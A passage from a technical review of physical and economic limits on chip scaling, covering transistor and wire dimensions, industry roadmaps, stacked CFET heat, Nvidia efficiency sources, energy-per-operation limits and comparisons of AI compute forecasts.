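| IRDS, 2020 | 12 nm | 14 nm | 12 nm | 38 nm |
| Xi and colleagues, 2026 | 10 nm | 16 nm | 10 nm | 36 nm |

The spacer figures for the two IRDS estimates are the space left over after the other dimensions are subtracted. In the first estimate, each spacer would have been half a nanometre thick, about the width of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal and too thin to insulate much. The 2020 edition kept the same gate length but left room for usable spacers and a wider contact.

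Contacts are hard to shrink because current must cross them from metal into silicon, and a smaller contact area means higher resistance. The 2020 edition estimated that resistance outside the channel already reduced transistors' on current by 40% or more.

Wires have a similar problem because their resistance rises as they narrow. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) assumes a resistance of 16 Ω per micrometre for a wire 40 nm wide and 889 Ω per micrometre for one 10 nm wide. That is a 56-fold increase, whereas geometry alone would account for a 16-fold increase if the wire's height shrank in proportion to its width. Copper wires need a lining to keep the metal from spreading into the insulator, and the lining can't thin as fast as the wire, so a smaller share of the cross-section is copper. Electrons also collide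 more often with the wire's surfaces and with the boundaries between its crystal grains. Other metals may help, so this is partly an engineering limit, but a narrower wire will always have a higher resistance.

### What the roadmaps project

The IRDS figures in Knobloch and colleagues, the most recent available for gate length, also show supply voltage falling only from 0.65 V to 0.6 V, which would cut switching energy by 15% if capacitance stayed the same. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* (2025), Hiramoto and Wakabayashi plot projections from the 2024 IRDS beside published results. They conclude that speed and energy are improving more slowly than before and that rising power density is now a critical concern.

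The roadmap's 2020 edition projected that switching energy would fall by an average of 11% per node, leaving 56% of the original energy after the five steps from 2020 to 2034. Under Dennard's rules, energy would have fallen to 34% of its previous value at each step, and to less than half a percent of the original after five. Chip area for the same circuit would shrink by 28% per node, so about five times as many circuits would fit in a given area by 2034.

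The same edition projected that clock speed at the normal supply voltage would rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025, then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034. If power density had to stay constant, the average clock would drop to 0.8 GHz by 2034. The two averages above give a roughly similar figure. Five times as many circuits, each using 56% of the energy, would give off 2.9 times as much heat at the same speed, so the clock would have to fall to about 1.1 GHz. At 0.8 GHz, each square millimetre would do only about a third more switching in 2034 than in 2020, despite having five times the circuits.

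Roadmaps of this kind set industry targets, and their dates often slip. The 2020 edition projected that chipmakers could stack complementary transistors in 2028, and imec now expects this in 2033. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post that checks older forecasts, finds that a later IRDS edition moved the date for an 8 nm metal half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. It quotes the roadmap's explanation that better layouts and packaging have made finer pitches less urgent.

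The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes a roadmap in which gate pitch soon stops shrinking. The roadmap names nodes in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 means "1.4 nm". Cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic, measured at right angles to the gate pitch.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
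|---|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | about 80 nm | about 3,360 nm² |

From A14 to A7, cell area falls by 35%, almost entirely because cells get shorter. Density rises about 1.5-fold in five years, whereas doubling every two years would give a 5.7-fold increase. Gate pitch stays at 42 nm through the A5 node. Earlier imec slides by Samavedam, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, projected that it would shrink to between 36 and 40 nm at A7.

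Semiconductor Digest reports that 2 nm transistors from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, are 14 to 15% faster than those of its 3 nm node at the same power. At the same speed, they use 24% less power at low voltage and 35% less at high voltage. These savings are larger than the average the IRDS projected in 2020, but this step included TSMC's one-time change from FinFETs to nanosheets.

### More transistors with the same gates

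Shorter cells account for most of the recent gains in logic density. Designers can shorten a cell without shortening the gate by using fewer but taller fins for each transistor, placing contacts directly above the gate instead of beside it, and moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) therefore projects that chip area per device will shrink faster than the smallest features.

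Memory cells on logic chips were already compact and have gained less from these methods. *The pace of progress* cites a finding that the memory cell in TSMC's improved 3 nm node was the same size as at 5 nm, and gives a density gain of just under 20% at 2 nm.

The next step is the CFET, which stacks the two complementary types of transistor one on top of the other. Knobloch and colleagues put the saving in cell area at about 40%. Benkhelifa and colleagues, who compare complete cell layouts using assumptions partly based on the IRDS, find 24%, because the wires and contacts that reach the lower transistor also need room. Lammers reports that TSMC researchers had built a working CFET inverter at a gate pitch of 48 nm by 2024. Mass production is harder because stacking adds steps that each need precise patterning. The 2023 lithography roadmap estimates that defects per exposure would have to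 fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than they do now.

Atom-thin channels come last in imec's plans, after silicon CFETs. They would allow gates of about 4 nm, but Xi and colleagues find that they would not reduce the pitch. Their analysis assumes a minimum gate length of 10 nm for either material, to leave room for the gate metal and insulator, and a 16 nm contact. In silicon, manufacturers grow heavily doped material at the ends of the channel to lower the contact resistance. This is difficult on a single layer of atoms, so the metal has to touch the sheet directly.

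In circuit simulations using the best contact resistance reported so far for atom-thin materials, the basic atom-thin CFET reached less than half of its target speed. Its total capacitance was about six times that of the channel, because the surrounding gate metal and wiring stay almost the same size when the channel narrows. A design with a much wider channel reached 90% of the target speed, but it relied on contacts that may be impossible to manufacture.

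### Why stacking makes heat worse

Stacking transistors puts the same switching into a smaller area, so power density rises unless the energy per switch falls as much as the area does. Nanosheets also conduct heat poorly because they are thin and surrounded by other materials, and in a stack the heat from one transistor may have to pass the other to escape.

Benkhelifa and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, simulated a small AI accelerator in two versions, one with CFETs and one with ordinary nanosheets. At 0.8 V the CFET version ran at 0.88 GHz and the nanosheet version at 0.68 GHz. The CFET version's individual cells were slower, but it was smaller and needed 12% less wire in total. It also used about a third more energy per operation, and its power density was 162 W/cm², compared with 70 W/cm² for the nanosheet version.

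A designer could instead trade the extra speed for a lower voltage. At 0.56 V the CFET chip ran at about 0.7 GHz, with a power density of 55 W/cm² and a temperature of 62 °C. The researchers compare this with a nanosheet chip that needs 1.0 V for the same speed and reaches 148 W/cm² and 125 °C. That comparison overstates the benefit, since by their own figures the nanosheet chip ran at 0.68 GHz on 0.8 V, with only 70 W/cm². Compared with the nanosheet chip at 0.8 V, the CFET lowers power density by about a fifth, and only if the designer gives up the higher clock speed.

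## What the limits mean for compute per dollar

Buyers of AI chips have so far noticed little effect from these limits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on such chips bought 49% more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Better transistors account for only part of this growth. Designers have also found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor, but several of these work only once.

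### Where Nvidia's gains came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), breaks down twelve years of progress in the company's chips by source. The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations per second when running a trained AI model. The B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as many, and 1,250 times as many per joule.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Room for more |
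|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | At most two more halvings |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5 | Little |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | Some, but slow |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | Some, depending on the AI model |
| Larger chips | 2 | Needs more silicon |

A factor of 3 in twelve years is less than 10% a year, but this understates what new nodes contributed, because the other gains also needed more transistors. The K20X has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre and the H100 has about 98 million, which made room for many more multipliers.

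Shorter numbers help because a multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that on a 45 nm chip, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules (1 pJ is 10⁻¹² J) and an 8-bit one uses 0.2 pJ. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and a 2-bit number only four, so this source of gains is nearly used up.

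Specialized instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. On the same 45 nm chip, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data takes about 30 pJ, which is 20 times the 1.5 pJ used by a single multiply-add. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, so eliminating the overhead would save only about a fifth of the total energy.

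The B200 is larger because Nvidia joined two dies, each as big as lithography allows, into one package. This doubles both the silicon and the performance, so it does not in itself make each operation cheaper. Packaging does save energy when it brings memory closer. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit word takes 640 pJ from a separate memory chip, 50 pJ from a large memory on the same chip and 5 pJ from a small one beside the multiplier. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and stacked high-bandwidth memory, not logic chips, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

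Epoch AI's price measure multiplies operations by their number of bits, which removes much of the effect of using shorter numbers. Some of that effect remains in the figure for the GB300, a 2025 Blackwell chip that is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI puts its performance per dollar at 2.33 times that of an H100 priced at $26,000, which implies that a GB300 costs about $42,000. At 16 bits, the GB300 does 2,500 trillion operations per second and the H100 does 989 trillion, so the GB300's performance per dollar is only 1.55 times the H100's.

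The gain per joule is even smaller. The GB300 uses up to 1,400 W, twice as much as the H100, and does only 26% more 16-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had doubled every two years, which would give a 2.7-fold gain in the three years between the two chips.

### The price of a transistor

Manufacturers make many copies of a chip on each wafer, a disc of silicon. If transistors shrink and the wafer costs the same, each transistor gets cheaper. But new nodes need more processing steps, so the wafer costs more.

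IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) sets targets for each new node, which is due every two to three years. Wafer cost should rise by less than 30%, the same circuit should take up at least 30% less area, and the chip should cost 15% less. If a node only just meets the first two targets, the chip costs 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 times as much, a saving of only 9%. To save 15%, manufacturers would have to keep the rise in wafer cost to 21% or shrink the area by 35%. Even a 15% saving per node would increase transistors per dollar by only 6% to 8% a year.

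Actual prices also show no recent gain in transistors per dollar. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) compares three generations of Nvidia servers, each with eight chips, in 2023 dollars. A dollar bought 0.9 million transistors in the V100 server of 2017, 1.9 million in the A100 server of 2020 and 1.8 million in the H100 server. Operations per dollar still doubled from the A100 to the H100, because each transistor performed 2.2 times as many operations. A 40% faster clock accounted for part of that increase, and better design for the rest.

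These figures are prices, which include memory and Nvidia's profit, rather than manufacturing costs. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300 offers 2.3 times at market prices. If the 2.5-fold gap between the two were all profit, competition could improve performance per dollar by as much as five or six nodes would at IEEE's cost target. The true gain is lower because the chips also differ in design.

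### The least energy an operation needs

Ho and colleagues estimate how many operations per joule an ordinary CMOS chip could ever perform. Their starting point is the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the circuit has to give off the lost entropy as heat, at least kT ln 2 per bit. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. (The paper gives 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT without the ln 2, but this hardly affects the result.)

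A real switch needs more energy, because heat would carry a bit across such a low barrier about half the time. An H100 with 10% activity performs about 2 × 10²⁷ switches in five years. If the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT), keeping the expected number of errors over that time to one takes about 63 kT per switch, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the practical floor at about 100 kT, though they note that it might be lower for AI models, which can tolerate some errors. Ho and colleagues use a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J, which includes both figures.

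They then count the switches per operation. A simple 4-bit multiplier takes 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can merge some gates. If 10% of those switch, an operation takes 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise this to 3,000.

Wires need energy too, because each switch also charges the wire that carries its signal. The energy per operation is

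E = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × V²)

where the researchers assume one wire per switch. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 pF per centimetre since at least 2007, because thinner wires also sit closer together. From the H100's power use, they estimate that the average wire is about five gate pitches long.

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
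|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches and wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

If every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per operation. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, allowing for unknown correlations between them, and added the two energies. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J) per operation. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

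The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with their 4-bit result, Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, and divide their result by 16. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 40- to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation. Real chips gain less than this assumption implies from using shorter numbers. For the same power, the H100 does only twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. If energy instead rises in proportion to the number of bits, the room for improvement is more than 800-fold.

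The estimate covers only digital chips that use electric charge, keep memory and logic separate, and discard the energy of each switch. It leaves out analog computing, optical connections, computing inside the memory, and reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy of each switch and could in principle go below the Landauer limit.

### How practical the limit is

Some of the favourable values are far beyond anything on an industry roadmap. A 12.5 nm wire implies a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, but the smallest practical pitch is probably about 36 nm. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that a current nanosheet transistor has a gate capacitance of about 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ F and uses 30 to 50 × 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch. Reaching even the least favourable value in the model, 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch, would require running that transistor at 0.125 V.

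With values the industry can reasonably expect to reach, the model gives a much smaller gain. If the gate pitch is 38 nm, the supply is 0.5 V, and gate and wire capacitances stay as they are, an operation with 300 switches uses 4.8 fJ in transistors and 2.9 fJ in wires. This gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule, only 12 times the GB300's peak of 1.1 × 10¹³. Designs that needed only 30 switches per operation would raise the gain to 120-fold. The 200-fold estimate is therefore closer to a physical limit than to a forecast of what engineers will build.

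Memory could be a tighter constraint. The model mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic unit, but Ho and colleagues note that reading from external memory takes about 5 pJ per bit. At that rate, reading one 4-bit number would take as much energy as 90,000 operations at their median limit. Chips that efficient would have to reuse each number many thousands of times or use memory that takes much less energy to read.

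Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, misread the estimate in the opposite direction. They cite it, along with an older paper, for an energy floor of about 100 fJ per operation, but Ho and colleagues' result is 0.2 fJ at 4 bits and 3.4 fJ at 16 bits. Dally describes an Nvidia test chip, made at TSMC's 5 nm node, that already uses far less than 100 fJ, at about 10 fJ per 4-bit operation at 0.46 V. The chip is tiny, and at its lowest voltage it runs at 152 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at 1.05 V.

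### Electricity and hardware

Higher energy efficiency makes computing cheaper only by lowering the electricity bill. Ho and colleagues use figures from 2023, when an H100 cost about $30,000. Running one for five years at 700 W takes about 31,000 kWh, which costs $3,000 at 10 cents per kWh. If the chip were free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, an 11-fold gain in compute per dollar. If efficiency also rose 200-fold, the electricity would cost $15 and the maximum gain would be 2,200-fold.

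A GB300 costs $42,000 and draws 1,400 W, so its electricity at the same rate costs $6,100 over five years. Free hardware would cut the total cost about eightfold. Ho and colleagues' limit is 160 times the GB300's efficiency at 16 bits and 440 times at 4 bits, so free hardware running at that limit would increase compute per dollar by at most about 1,300-fold at 16 bits and 3,500-fold at 4 bits. For the older figures, counting the whole eight-chip H100 server, at the price and power Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give, reduces the 11-fold gain to eightfold, before cooling is included.

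The eightfold ceiling could rise if hardware were cheap, because operators could buy more chips and run each one slowly at a lower voltage, as Nvidia ran its test chip. Going from 0.7 V to 0.5 V halves the switching energy, which would roughly double the ceiling.

At present rates of progress, electricity will only slowly become a larger cost than hardware. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and efficiency by 40%, the cost of electricity relative to hardware rises by about 6% a year and takes more than a decade to double. Efficiency would reach the median limit before electricity becomes the larger cost. That limit is 207 times the efficiency of the H100 in 2022, and growth of 40% a year would reach it in 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 within one standard deviation. At the same rate, the 12-fold gain over the GB300 that foreseeable transistors allow would run out in about 2032.

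AI developers can also get more computing by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. Better software makes each operation more useful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, much faster than hardware alone could explain.

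### What the forecasts disagree about

Published forecasts differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because they cover different quantities. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) projects the speed of graphics chips. It also cites Veedrac's estimate of transistor density and Cotra's estimate of computing prices. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) examines energy efficiency.

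| Forecast | Quantity | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Operations per joule | About 200-fold gain | None |
| Forethought | Operations per joule | About 100-fold gain with current technology, a million-fold near the Landauer limit | None |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Operations per dollar | 10- to 100-fold gain | About 15 years |
| Epoch AI | Speed of one chip at 32 bits | Plateau at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2027–2035 |
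| Veedrac | Transistor density | 20- to 100-fold gain | None |
| Cotra | Price of computing | About a million-fold fall from 2020 | None |

The first two rows are not independent, because Forethought takes its figure for current technology from Ho and colleagues. Forethought's higher figure assumes 10 bit erasures per 8-bit operation, each at the Landauer limit. If each erasure used the 100 kT that reliable switching needs, the remaining gain would fall from more than six orders of magnitude to about four. Ordinary logic also erases far more than 10 bits per multiplication, so getting close to the limit would require a different kind of circuit.

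Cotra's estimate is harder to reconcile with the physics. Even with free hardware, a 200-fold gain in efficiency makes computing only a few thousand times cheaper at current electricity prices. A million-fold fall in cost would need much cheaper electricity or something other than ordinary CMOS. Veedrac's estimate is compatible with Ho and colleagues' because it concerns density, and packing transistors more closely does not by itself reduce the energy each one uses. Its upper end depends on stacking many layers of logic.

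Epoch AI's dates have weaker support. Its model, fitted to 1,948 graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, predicts speed from the number of cores and the size in the node's name. The model assumes that this size cannot fall below 0.7 nm, and its median dates are 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the limit on cores. But imec's A7 node, due in 2033, is "0.7 nm" in name only, and its gates will be 42 nm apart. Reaching the model's limit will therefore be weak evidence that transistors can no longer improve. The model also leaves out stacked chips and the matrix circuits that do most AI arithmetic.

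The model's figure of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar appears to be a slip. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about that many operations in three years, so the figure would be right only if the chip cost $1.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hardly disagree with Ho and colleagues about physics, though they sound more pessimistic. They consider a 100,000-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of transistors by 2043 nearly impossible, and that is far more than Ho and colleagues think CMOS allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say AI needs such large gains, from hardware or software, because they estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and use this as their guide to what human-level AI requires. Performing 10²¹ operations per second would take a million H100s, with an electricity bill of about $100,000 an hour. A 200-fold gain in efficiency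 would cut the bill to $500 an hour, still far above the $25 an hour they set as the cost of human labour.

Performing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, Cotra's estimate for the brain, would take one to ten H100s. Electricity for those chips costs 10 cents to $1 an hour by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, even without further progress in transistors.
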